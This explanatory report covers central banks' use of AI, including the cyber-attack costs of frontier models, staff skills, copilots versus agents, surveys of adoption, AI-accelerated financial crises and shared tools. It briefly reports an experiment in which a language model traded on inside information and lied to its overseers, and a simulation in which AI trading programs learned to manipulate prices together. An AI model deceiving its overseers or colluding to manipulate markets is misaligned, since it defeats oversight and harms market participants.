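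Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on exercises that required it to find and exploit a planted weakness. Aldasoro and colleagues report that it completed 68.6% of the expert-level exercises, more than any earlier model, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% weeks later. Both models also took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts. Stronger models have come out since.

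Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the costs may favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system all the time. At the prices they use, one full attack with Mythos Preview would cost about $5,000–10,000. If a central bank had 200 systems and reviewing each took as many tokens as an attack, one round of reviews with the same model would cost $1–2 million. The bank would have to repeat some of the reviews whenever its software changed.

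Defenders have advantages too, since they can inspect their own code and fix a weakness before anyone else knows about it. Monthly security fixes to the web browser Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Newly published critical vulnerabilities in all kinds of software also rose, from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Many of these weaknesses had existed for years, so the rise does not mean that software suddenly became less safe. Aldasoro and colleagues note that the count also depends on how much software there is and how many researchers are examining it.

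Cyber defence complicates the choice between the cloud and a central bank's own machines. A bank that runs all its AI on-premises keeps its code private but may be unable to use the best models for finding weaknesses. As a compromise, it could have a closed model in the cloud review the open source software it uses, since that code is already public. For its own payment software, the bank could use an open-weight model on-premises or negotiate secure access to a stronger one.

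Aldasoro and colleagues recommend that central banks and supervisors work with national security agencies and the financial industry to give defenders access to the most capable models before attackers get it. They also see a case for coordinated searches for software weaknesses. If 50 banks use the same software, a bank that pays to find a flaw protects the other 49 but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each bank has an incentive to wait for another to do the search.

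Finding a weakness helps only if someone fixes it in time. If a central bank runs its systems on its own premises, its staff have to install the fix. A cloud provider may do it sooner and for all its customers at once, but a flaw the provider misses can expose them all. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) warns that shared infrastructure and common providers can spread cyber incidents quickly. If a central bank and the commercial banks it supervises all rely on one cloud provider, an attack on that provider could simultaneously stop customers' payments and shut down the systems the central bank needs to lend those banks cash.

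## Staff, skills and the division of work

Central banks need staff to test each new model, install security fixes and notice when a summary leaves out a missed loan payment. These jobs need different people, some of whom are hard to hire.

### Who needs which skills

Crisanto, Ehrentraud and colleagues work at the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the BIS that trains supervisors. *Smart supervision* (2025), their paper, describes how nine financial authorities train supervisors to work with new technology, and lists the AI skills that five groups of staff might need. The table adds a question each group should be able to answer.

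| Staff | Main skills | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Use basic AI tools, know their limits and follow the rules | May this file go into the chatbot? |
| Front-line supervisors | Use AI in supervision and discuss a commercial bank's AI with its staff | Does the summary leave out anything serious? |
| Policy analysts | Apply existing rules to AI | Do the rules on credit models cover a bank's new LLM? |
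| AI engineers | Choose suitable systems and help departments run them securely | Does the tool still work after the supplier's update? |
| Managers | Set the strategy, allocate resources and oversee AI use | Who will check the output, and do they have time? |

Managers should be able to spot a misleading test result, even if they do not know how to train a model. If one record in 1,000 contains an error, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, and a manager who asks only about accuracy might approve it.

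For economists and supervisors, knowledge of their own subject matters at least as much as knowledge of AI. Anyone who knows roughly how much a country's households owe will notice a figure that is a thousand times too small, which someone who has taken a course on prompts but never worked with the figures may miss.

Engineers know the technology but may not know what supervisors do day to day. This depends largely on where the engineers work. The Czech National Bank's *New AI Division to be established in the Information Systems Department* announces a team inside the IT department. In Singapore's central bank, data scientists also work in other units, where they build their own tools on a shared platform.

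### Why specialists are hard to hire

In a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks, almost 90% said that recruiting had become harder over the previous five years (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, BIS Bulletin no. 100, 2025). Cyber security, IT, data science and AI were among the hardest areas to recruit for. The 90% figure covers recruitment in general, so AI explains only part of the difficulty.

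Bell and colleagues suggest that public institutions may be unable to match private salaries for the best AI specialists, though they give no figures for the gap. They add that candidates may see few chances of promotion. An economist who wants to influence policy may regard a central bank as the best employer in the country, but a young software engineer may never have considered working for one.

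Legal limits on recruitment also make hiring harder, and they affected 58% of central banks in the same survey. Rules on how banks find candidates, such as recruiting only through civil service exams, affected 47%, and citizenship requirements affected 43%. If these are all shares of the same group, at least 32% of central banks face both restrictions and could not hire a foreign engineer even if they had the money.

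Central banks can also add to the competition for specialists through their supervision. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reports that closer scrutiny by India's central bank has led financial firms to hire security chiefs when skilled people are scarce. The Reserve Bank needs people with similar skills to carry out that scrutiny.

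Some central banks are also short of money for new posts. The Irish Times' *Central Bank eyes job cuts after staff more than doubled to 2,225* (2026) reports that the governor of Ireland's central bank has warned staff of the need to cut costs. Cuts like these make it harder to add a team of engineers, even if they have nothing to do with AI.

Contractors can fill a gap quickly, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave. If a supplier changes the model behind a tool after the contractor who built it has left, the bank needs an employee who understands the code. Bell and colleagues therefore consider contractors best suited to short-term gaps and specific projects. Sharing experience with other central banks, as the BIS recommends, reduces the number of skilled people each bank needs.

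### What Asia-Pacific central banks reported

SEACEN sent an online survey to 33 central banks and monetary authorities and published the results in January 2026. Nineteen replied, including 13 of SEACEN's 19 full members. The questions covered the use of AI, its benefits and risks, obstacles, budgets, and the role of leadership and cooperation between departments.

| Answer | Institutions | Share of the 19 |
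|---|---:|---:|
| Use AI tools | 17 | 89% |
| Use AI for economic analysis, forecasting or policy analysis | 18 | 95% |
| Use AI in human resources | 9 | 47% |
| Hope to save money with AI | 8 | 42% |
| See a lack of talent to use AI as a risk | 10 | 53% |
| See the replacement of workers as a risk | 5 | 26% |

More institutions reported using AI for economic analysis than reported using AI at all. At least one institution may have counted a planned use, or understood the two questions differently. SEACEN also counted pilot projects and systems that follow rules written by people, so the 89% does not show how many institutions had skilled staff.

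Ten institutions worried about lacking talent and five about AI replacing workers. This fits the recruitment figures, but the numbers are small. SEACEN did not include skills among the six obstacles in its results, so the skills shortage cannot be ranked against cyber security and risk management (84%) or technical and data problems (79%). In their written answers, respondents described competition with private employers and large differences between departments in how well staff understood AI.

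The IT department was the most common user of AI, at 15 institutions. Economic research used it at 11 and financial stability or supervision at 10. One institution limited formal use to a coding assistant in the IT department, while another had approved a general assistant for everyone. Staff at the second institution will learn more about AI by using it, but they have more opportunities to misuse it.

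Five institutions had no AI budget, six spent less than 5% of their technology budget on AI, and only three spent more.

### Training

A central bank that can't hire enough specialists has to train its existing staff, but many banks were slow to start. In its Fintech Benchmarks for 2024, Central Banking found that 13 of 35 central banks trained staff in AI, 17 did not, and five planned to.

The nine authorities that Crisanto and colleagues surveyed in early 2025 were more active, but they are not a random sample, and some are supervisors rather than central banks. Crisanto and colleagues propose a cycle in which an authority works out which skills each role needs, compares them with what staff can do, trains people to close the gaps, and uses the results to improve the next round. Technology experts help identify the gaps, since a training department may not know enough about AI to do so.

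Singapore's central bank expects every employee to be competent in six digital areas, including AI, data and cyber security. It also defines more than 150 skills for technology jobs, with up to five levels for each skill. A cyber security consultant can therefore see what to learn next, but someone has to keep all the definitions up to date.

The central bank of the Philippines aimed to have 25% of staff attend AI workshops by 2025 and 90% have advanced AI capabilities by 2029. Attendance is easy to count but proves little, and it is doubtful that 90% of staff need advanced skills. The bank has begun to use better measures, such as whether trained staff build useful tools, whether the tools save time, and whether the intended users adopt them.

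Those measures suit people who build tools. To test people who only read the output, a central bank could hide ten mistakes in a set of AI summaries and count how many they find before and after a training course.

Training takes staff time even when the course is free. Five days a year for each of 3,000 employees is 15,000 working days, about what 68 people work in a year. Some of the training will also go out of date. Crisanto and colleagues expect coding skills to lose importance as AI systems write more of the code, so it makes sense to spend more training time on checking results and understanding data.

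Shared courses reduce the cost of preparing material. The Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review* reports nearly 2,000 participants from financial authorities in the institute's online courses that year. One of the five courses was on technology.

### AI as an assistant or an agent

The skills a central bank needs depend on how much work it hands over to AI. Bell and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, AI "copilots" help people with their existing tasks. In the other, AI agents carry out well-defined tasks with little human involvement, while people oversee them, interpret the findings and make the important decisions. The second scenario needs more engineers and data specialists, and everyone else spends more time supervising AI. The scenarios are two ends of a range, and a central bank can be at different points for different tasks.

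Suppose the head of supervision is about to meet a commercial bank's chief executive and asks an analyst for a briefing. The analyst has to collect and check the bank's latest figures, compare them with earlier ones, read the inspection reports and write four pages on what matters.

With a copilot, the analyst still goes through all these steps. The AI summarises an inspection report, writes the code for a chart and suggests wording, but the analyst requests each piece and sees it before using it. If the draft puts bad loans at 2% of the total and the analyst remembers 5%, they can look up the figure in a minute. The analyst remains the author of the briefing and is responsible for it.

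With agents, the analyst could ask for the whole briefing at once. *Agentic AI*, by Bruno of the Bank of Italy, describes an existing system that does this for inflation reports. One agent fetches the data, a second looks for missing or unusual values, a third identifies trends, and a fourth produces the charts and text. Bruno also built an index of the health of Italy's banking system, which supervisors could adapt to a single bank. It combines four measures, each expressed in standard deviations from its average. A value between −1 and +1 is normal, and one below −2 is a sign of severe stress.

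For a bank with serious loan problems, the calculation might look like this:

| Measure | Weight | Distance from average (positive is healthier) | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad loans | 30% | −3.0 | −0.90 |
| Capital | 30% | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Liquid assets | 20% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Market risk | 20% | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| **Index** | | | **−1.25** |

A high share of bad loans is unhealthy, so the system has to reverse the sign of that measure. If it doesn't, bad loans add 0.90 to the index instead of subtracting it, and the index comes out at +0.55. The briefing would then describe a troubled bank as normal. The second agent might flag the bad loans as unusual, but that figure is correct, and the mistake comes one step later.

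An analyst who had built the index piece by piece would probably wonder why bad loans had improved it, but a reviewer could miss the problem because the finished briefing presents a plausible number and explains it fluently.

| | With a copilot | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's work | Writes the briefing with help | Sets the task and reviews the result |
| When the analyst can spot a mistake | At every step | Mainly at the end, unless the system pauses for checks |
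| What the analyst answers for | The briefing | The review and the decision to use the briefing |
| What the tool's owner answers for | Which data and uses are allowed | The same, plus the calculations and the points at which the system must stop |

More of the checking therefore has to happen before anyone uses the agents. The tool's owner could run the index on past data for a bank that failed. If the index rises as the bank's loans go bad, something is wrong. Bruno's system also records the source and time of every output and keeps monthly copies, so a reviewer can repeat the work. These records would show where the bad-loan figure came from, but someone would still have to check how the system used it.

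If agents prepare 20 briefings a week and each takes two hours to review properly, reviewing them will fill one analyst's 40-hour week. A manager who expects the agents to free that analyst for other work will get poorer reviews.

In April 2025, Bell and colleagues thought AI agents could transform central banks' work over the next decade, though test versions at the time had mixed results even at booking a flight. Their timetable now looks slow. Central Banking's *AI agents are ‘transformative’ for economic research* reports the economist Anton Korinek's view that agents are already removing technical barriers in his field.

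Perez-Cruz (2026), who co-wrote the bulletin, has since built a system that an ordinary AI coding agent can use for economic analysis. *MaRCo@BIS* presents its written workflows, verified model specifications and tested reference material. Experts can verify a standard model in advance, and the agent can then reuse it instead of generating its own version each time. Experts still have to judge whether the model is right for the question.

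### How junior staff learn judgement

Senior analysts can often spot a bad briefing because they have written many themselves. If agents write the briefings, junior analysts may never get that practice. SEACEN lists the erosion of core analytical skills among the concerns raised in its survey, but it did not measure whether staff at any central bank had become less skilled.

Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds that AI and robots can most readily replace jobs in industries with younger workforces, such as finance. The comparison is between industries, so it does not show that the youngest employees within a bank or central bank would lose their tasks first.

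Some of the lost practice may not matter. Copying figures into a table teaches an analyst little after the first few times, and a junior analyst who can ask an AI system about an unfamiliar rule may learn faster than one who has to wait for a busy colleague. The loss is more serious when the task involves a choice, such as which of a bank's problems to put on the first page.

Junior analysts could get much less practice if agents write most of the briefings. Suppose ten junior analysts together write 200 briefings a year, so each writes 60 over three years. If agents took over 90% of the briefings, each analyst would write only six in that time.

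The central bank could have each junior write eight briefings a year instead of two, or 24 over three years. The extra 60 briefings a year would take 120 working days, not counting review time, which is a third of the 360 days that the agents would otherwise save. But if agents also prepared those briefings and the juniors wrote theirs without seeing the agents' versions, supervisors could compare the two to train the analysts and test the agents at the same time.

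SEACEN proposes apprenticeships in which policy teams work with data scientists for several months. This would help each side understand the other, but a data scientist cannot teach a junior supervisor how to recognise a badly run bank. Mentoring by experienced supervisors is more useful for that. Crisanto and colleagues recommend mentoring as a way to keep knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff retire or change jobs.

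Bell and colleagues report that many central banks also worry about whether experienced staff can learn new ways of working. Mentoring could help with this too, since the junior colleague may know the AI tools better than the mentor.

Central banks can also change what they look for in recruits. Stefania Paredes Fuentes of Slovakia's central bank emphasises critical thinking and communication in *What do central banks need from economics graduates*, from the Stone Centre at UCL, and calls for better assessment. An applicant's polished essay is now weak evidence of either skill. An interviewer could instead give the applicant an AI-written briefing containing a mistake, and ask what is wrong and how to explain it to the governor.

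## How central banks compare, and whether caution is a weakness

Central banks compete for such recruits with the firms they supervise, many of which are further along with AI. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed both groups between October 2025 and January 2026 about their use of AI. The centre is part of the University of Cambridge, and its partners for the report included the BIS, the IMF and the World Bank.

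### Firms and their supervisors

The centre received 628 responses. Of these, 149 came from traditional financial institutions such as banks and insurers, 203 from fintechs (newer companies built around digital technology), 146 from companies that sell AI to the financial sector, and 130 from financial authorities. About 60 of the authorities were central banks, and most of the others regulated securities, insurance or banking.

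Respondents rated their own progress on a five-stage scale: little or no use, exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming. The centre counts scaling and transforming as advanced adoption.

| | Fintechs | Traditional institutions | Financial authorities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced adoption of AI overall | 47% | 30% | 19% |
| Older machine learning methods, at least in pilot | 76% | 73% | 53% |
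| Generative AI, at least in pilot | 69% | 75% | 52% |
| AI agents, at least in pilot | 57% | 45% | 28% |

Of the 352 firms, 40% were at an advanced stage, compared with 19% of authorities (25 of 130). Fintechs account for much of this gap, and without them the firms' share is 30%, about 1.6 times that of the authorities. The survey measured each group's progress at a single point in time, so it can't show which was adopting AI faster, although Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* describes firms as adopting it at more than twice the rate of their supervisors.

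The top stage, "transforming", also means different things for the two groups. For a firm, it means that AI is changing its strategy and giving it a competitive advantage, while for an authority it means that AI has become a key building block of supervision. Only two authorities chose this stage.

Central banks could be well ahead of other authorities or well behind them. The share of central banks that are advanced could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 25 advanced authorities are central banks, to 42%, if all of them are.

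A country's income seems to matter about as much as whether an institution is a firm or an authority. In rich countries, 33% of authorities and 51% of firms were at an advanced stage, compared with 10% and 32% in emerging and developing economies. Authorities in rich countries were about level with firms in poorer ones.

The centre says authorities have progressed more slowly than firms because competition pushes firms to turn AI into profit quickly, while authorities have stricter purchasing rules and less tolerance for risk. Authorities also have less money, weaker data systems and fewer technical staff. A central bank may be acting sensibly if it holds back because a failure would harm the public, but being unable to hire engineers can also hold back a bank that has not chosen to be cautious.

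Many authorities also know little about how firms use AI. Only 24% collected data on it, 34% planned to start within two years, and 43% had no plans to. Fewer collected data on firms' dependence on outside suppliers (18%) or on AI-related cyber risks (13%), and 5% tracked whether AI was making markets move together.

### What British and Japanese firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey of firms about AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a share of 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn against comparing these figures directly, because the respondents and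 the scope of the survey changed. Participation was also voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire described how much freedom they gave AI agents.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---:|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
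| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to let agents handle tasks as sensitive as trading or starting payments within the following year.

Firms that are ahead in using AI may still have weak controls. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously.

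A Bank of Japan survey found even wider use of generative AI. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports that most institutions said the technology was usable but needed improvement in all areas, so high adoption does not mean that firms have found a way to rely on it.

### Central banks' plans and practice

AI became a priority for many central banks only recently. Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 44 central banks, 50% named AI a key goal of their strategic plans for 2026, up from 30.8% in 2025. This was the largest increase for any goal, although data was still more common, at 79.5%.

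A different set of central banks must have answered in 2025, because no whole number out of 44 gives 30.8%. The published 2025 figures for AI and data both fit a sample of 39 banks, 12 of which named AI. If all 39 answered again in 2026, five of the 44 banks were new. Even if all five named AI, 17 of the original 39 (44%) must have named it too. The increase is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than 19 percentage points.

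A central bank can set a goal for AI in its plans and still make little use of it in daily work. In OMFIF's 2025 survey of public investors, 61% of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way.

In a separate study of 10 central banks, published in November 2025, OMFIF found that the most advanced users of AI were also the most worried about its risks. They had seen how often AI tools misread unusual situations, which are the ones reserve managers most need to understand. Small teams and tight budgets often held back less advanced central banks, and one participant said they were lagging but could not do so forever.

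### Why the figures do not form a trend

Each survey asked different institutions a different question.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| IFC, autumn 2024 | Central banks | Use generative AI | 88% |
| OMFIF, 2025 | Central banks | Get no meaningful support from AI yet | 61% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025–26 | Central banks and other authorities | Have generative AI at least in pilot | 52% |
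| Central Banking, 2026 | Central banks | Name AI as a key goal | 50% |
| Bank of Japan, 2026 | Japanese financial institutions | Use generative AI | Over 90% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | UK financial firms | Use any kind of AI | 86% |

The IFC's figure was 88% and the Cambridge centre's, little more than a year later, was 52%, but the use of generative AI is very unlikely to have fallen that much. More than half of the authorities in the Cambridge survey were not central banks, and a central bank can use generative AI informally without having a pilot.

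The IFC's 88% and the Bank of Japan's figure both count any use of AI, however small, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from them that central banks have almost caught up with firms.

### Could AI speed up a financial crisis?

The strongest argument against waiting is that AI may change how firms behave in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, start from the choice a commercial bank faces when prices suddenly fall. If the trouble will pass, the bank should keep its assets or buy more while they are cheap. If a crisis is coming, it should sell before everyone else does, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt.

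Suppose a bank can sell bonds now for EUR 98 million. If it waits, they will be worth EUR 100 million if the trouble passes and EUR 80 million if there is a crisis. If the probability of a crisis is p, waiting is worth EUR (100 − 20p) million on average. This equals EUR 98 million when p is 10%, so a bank that cares only about the average should sell if it thinks the probability of a crisis is above 10%.

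Suppose the central bank promises to lend against the bonds, so that their value would fall only to EUR 92 million in a crisis. Waiting is then worth 100 − 8p, and the bank should sell only if the probability of a crisis exceeds 25%. A credible promise can prevent some of the sales that would have caused the crisis. But if prices can collapse in an hour and the central bank needs three hours to approve a loan, the promise does little, and the bank will again sell once the probability of a crisis exceeds 10%.

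Human managers face the same choice, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that with AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. AI systems could calm markets by buying during small shocks and still make the rare large ones worse. A central bank watching only daily price movements might then conclude that AI had made the system safer.

They also expect AI systems to act alike, because many firms will buy them from the same few suppliers and train them on similar data. Firms do rely on a few suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, and in the UK the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. But firms that share a supplier won't necessarily make the same trades. Four of the five most common uses in the Cambridge survey were in the back office, such as automating processes and writing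 software.

The British survey suggests that fully automatic AI trading is still rare. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades. Danielsson and Uthemann expected competition to reward firms that took people out of these decisions, but about eighteen months later that had not happened on a large scale.

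This evidence is reassuring, but markets could still speed up. Older trading programs, which follow rules written by people, already act in fractions of a second and have caused sudden crashes. People can also amplify a panic if their AI assistants all recommend selling and they all agree. The Chinese article describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School, an American business school, in which AI programs gradually learned to manipulate prices together without communicating. The Bank of England's financial stability committee warned about the risk in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what could happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

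### Faster tools for central banks

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks set up lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross a threshold. Officials would decide in advance on the threshold, who could borrow and what assets borrowers must pledge. Such a facility needs reliable data and fast software but not AI, so part of their case is for acting faster, with or without AI. They think some interventions will also need AI, because no fixed set of rules can cover every crisis.

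Automatic lending can go wrong even if the software works. Suppose the system checks the market every minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. It makes 120,000 checks a year, so it would open the facility by mistake about once a year. With a stricter threshold, the system would give fewer false alarms but might react too late in a real crisis. A mistaken loan need not cost much if the borrower has pledged good assets. The greater danger is that banks take more risks because they expect to be rescued, so Danielsson and Uthemann would ask for safeguards such as lending less than the assets are worth.

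Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links between the AI systems of central banks and firms. A central bank's system could ask a bank's AI what it would do if bond prices fell by 10%, then combine the answers from many banks to look for dangerous feedback. This could be very useful for testing emergency plans, but a firm's AI may not act as it said it would. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers about it. A central bank would need to compare the answers with the firms' actual trades.

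Even they think AI could not predict the worst crises, because the data that would reveal them often arrive too late. AI may therefore be least reliable for the most important decisions. This limits what central banks should let AI decide, though they can still use it to run more tests than their staff could.

### Does caution make sense?

The case for caution rests mainly on public accountability, confidential data and the consequences of mistakes. These are strong reasons against some uses of AI but hardly matter for others.

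Public accountability is a good reason to keep people in charge of interest rates and penalties for banks, but a poor reason to stop a statistician from using AI to look for errors. According to a summary of World Bank research in the Cambridge report, authorities in emerging economies agree that supervisors must keep the final say and be able to explain their decisions. Emergency lending is a harder case because waiting for a person's approval could defeat its purpose. To act quickly and remain accountable, central banks can have officials approve the lending rule beforehand and answer publicly for its results. Central banks also have to answer for the harm they cause by acting too late.

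One participant told OMFIF that a leak of confidential data could be politically damaging as well as expensive. That risk justifies strict limits on tools that can read supervisory files or the details of a country's reserves.

The harm a mistake can do also depends on the task. Suppose a tool saves 2,000 hours of work a year at $80 an hour, or $160,000, and its only serious risk is a leak that would cost $5 million. The tool is worth using if the chance of a leak is below 3.2% a year. If the chance is 5%, the central bank should wait for better security, though it could immediately start using the tool on published reports alone. Real decisions are harder to calculate because nobody can put an exact dollar value on lost trust.

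A central bank that waits also gains less experience with AI. According to the World Bank summary, the authorities in emerging economies that used generative AI in more sophisticated ways had generally been experimenting with a broad range of AI for six to eight years. Starting early may have helped them, although authorities with more money and skills also find it easier to start early. Small projects on public data let a cautious central bank gain some of this experience at little risk.

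### Understanding AI without using it

A central bank can know a lot about how others use AI while using little of it itself. It can ask firms which decisions depend on AI, who supplies the systems and whether a person can stop them, and it does not need to give confidential files to a chatbot to do so. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and its banking supervisor have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, which includes discussing the risks with firms.

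The usual reasons for caution therefore do not explain why 43% of authorities had no plans to collect data on firms' AI use. Some may lack the staff or legal power to ask, and others may oversee firms that use hardly any AI. But a supervisor in a country with 15 banks could put ten questions to each in a week or two.

Answers from firms are only a start, because the firms may not know enough either. In the British survey, only 24% of firms said they had an in-depth understanding of AI systems from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Supervisors who have tested similar systems are better able to question those assurances. Experience of using AI helps a central bank understand it, but supervisors can get much of that experience from experiments, without relying on AI for decisions.

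Central banks also need to understand AI to set interest rates. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech given in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, the BIS's general manager, Hernández de Cos (2026), said that AI leaves central banks' objectives unchanged but makes the economy harder to read. Because AI affects investment, productivity and financial markets at once, it is harder to estimate how much an economy can produce without pushing up inflation, and what interest rate would keep it stable.

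He described three scenarios for the long run. AI could permanently raise growth by a limited amount, or it could improve itself and cause explosive growth. In both cases, the interest rate that keeps the economy stable would rise. In the third scenario, automation takes so much income from workers that they can't buy what the economy produces, and the rate would rise at first and then fall below its pre-AI level. A central bank that mistook the third scenario for either of the others could keep interest rates too high while demand was weakening.

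Hernández de Cos also warned that AI companies increasingly pay for their investment with debt, much of it from private lenders whose exposure is hard to see. If the investment earns less than expected, the losses could spread well beyond technology companies. Whether or not it used AI, a central bank would need to know which of its banks had lent to these companies.

He emphasised measurement, judgement and learning from other countries, and did not urge central banks to adopt AI faster themselves. The Cambridge report goes further and, as Reuters notes, calls on regulators to adopt AI agents to match the systems they oversee. The case for this is strongest for work that people cannot do quickly enough, such as watching thousands of trades for signs of a panic. Only 20% of authorities were using or testing AI to monitor risks to the whole financial system, and just 4% had fully deployed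 it.

### What central banks can share

Sharing tools matters most to small central banks, because the cost of developing software depends little on the size of the institution using it. Suppose a supervision tool costs $1 million to build and $50,000 to adapt for each central bank. If 20 central banks each built and adapted their own, they would spend $21 million in total. If they built one together, they would spend $2 million, or $100,000 each. For a central bank with a yearly budget of $20 million, sharing would cut the cost from over 5% of its budget to 0.5%. A central bank with a budget of $1 billion would save the same amount but might prefer a tool designed for its own needs.

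In his speech, Hernández de Cos described a similar trade-off for whole countries, where building their own AI capacity would make them more resilient but could waste money by duplicating what already exists. He suggested that smaller economies could specialise in applications for local needs and languages. Small central banks could do the same by taking a shared tool and adding their own definitions, laws and test cases.

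The BIS Innovation Hub's projects on money laundering and online prices are examples of shared tools. The Cambridge report also lists the Hub's Project Nadim, which explores how countries can share patterns of fraud, and Project Gaia, which extracts climate risk data from companies' reports. Project Noor, which is about explaining AI models to supervisors, could be especially useful to a central bank that has to question a commercial bank's model but has no engineers of its own.

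Central banks may also be able to learn from one another's data without exchanging it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, the approach from Project Aurora in which institutions keep their data and share only a model's parameters. They are too optimistic in arguing that nobody can trace these parameters back to the original data, since some trained models can reproduce parts of their training data. Authorities would still need to test the shared model for leaks.

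Shared tools have other limits. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the launch of the Cambridge report that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI. Free software provides neither. A common tool could also give 20 central banks the same blind spot, much as a common supplier could for commercial banks. They could reduce this risk by having a few of the central banks check the tool's results with a different method.

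Questionnaires cost less to share than software, so a small central bank could adapt the British questions and send them to its own banks. If its largest bank belongs to a foreign group, the group's home supervisor may already know which AI systems the bank uses. The central bank could ask at a supervisory college, where the supervisors of an international bank meet.
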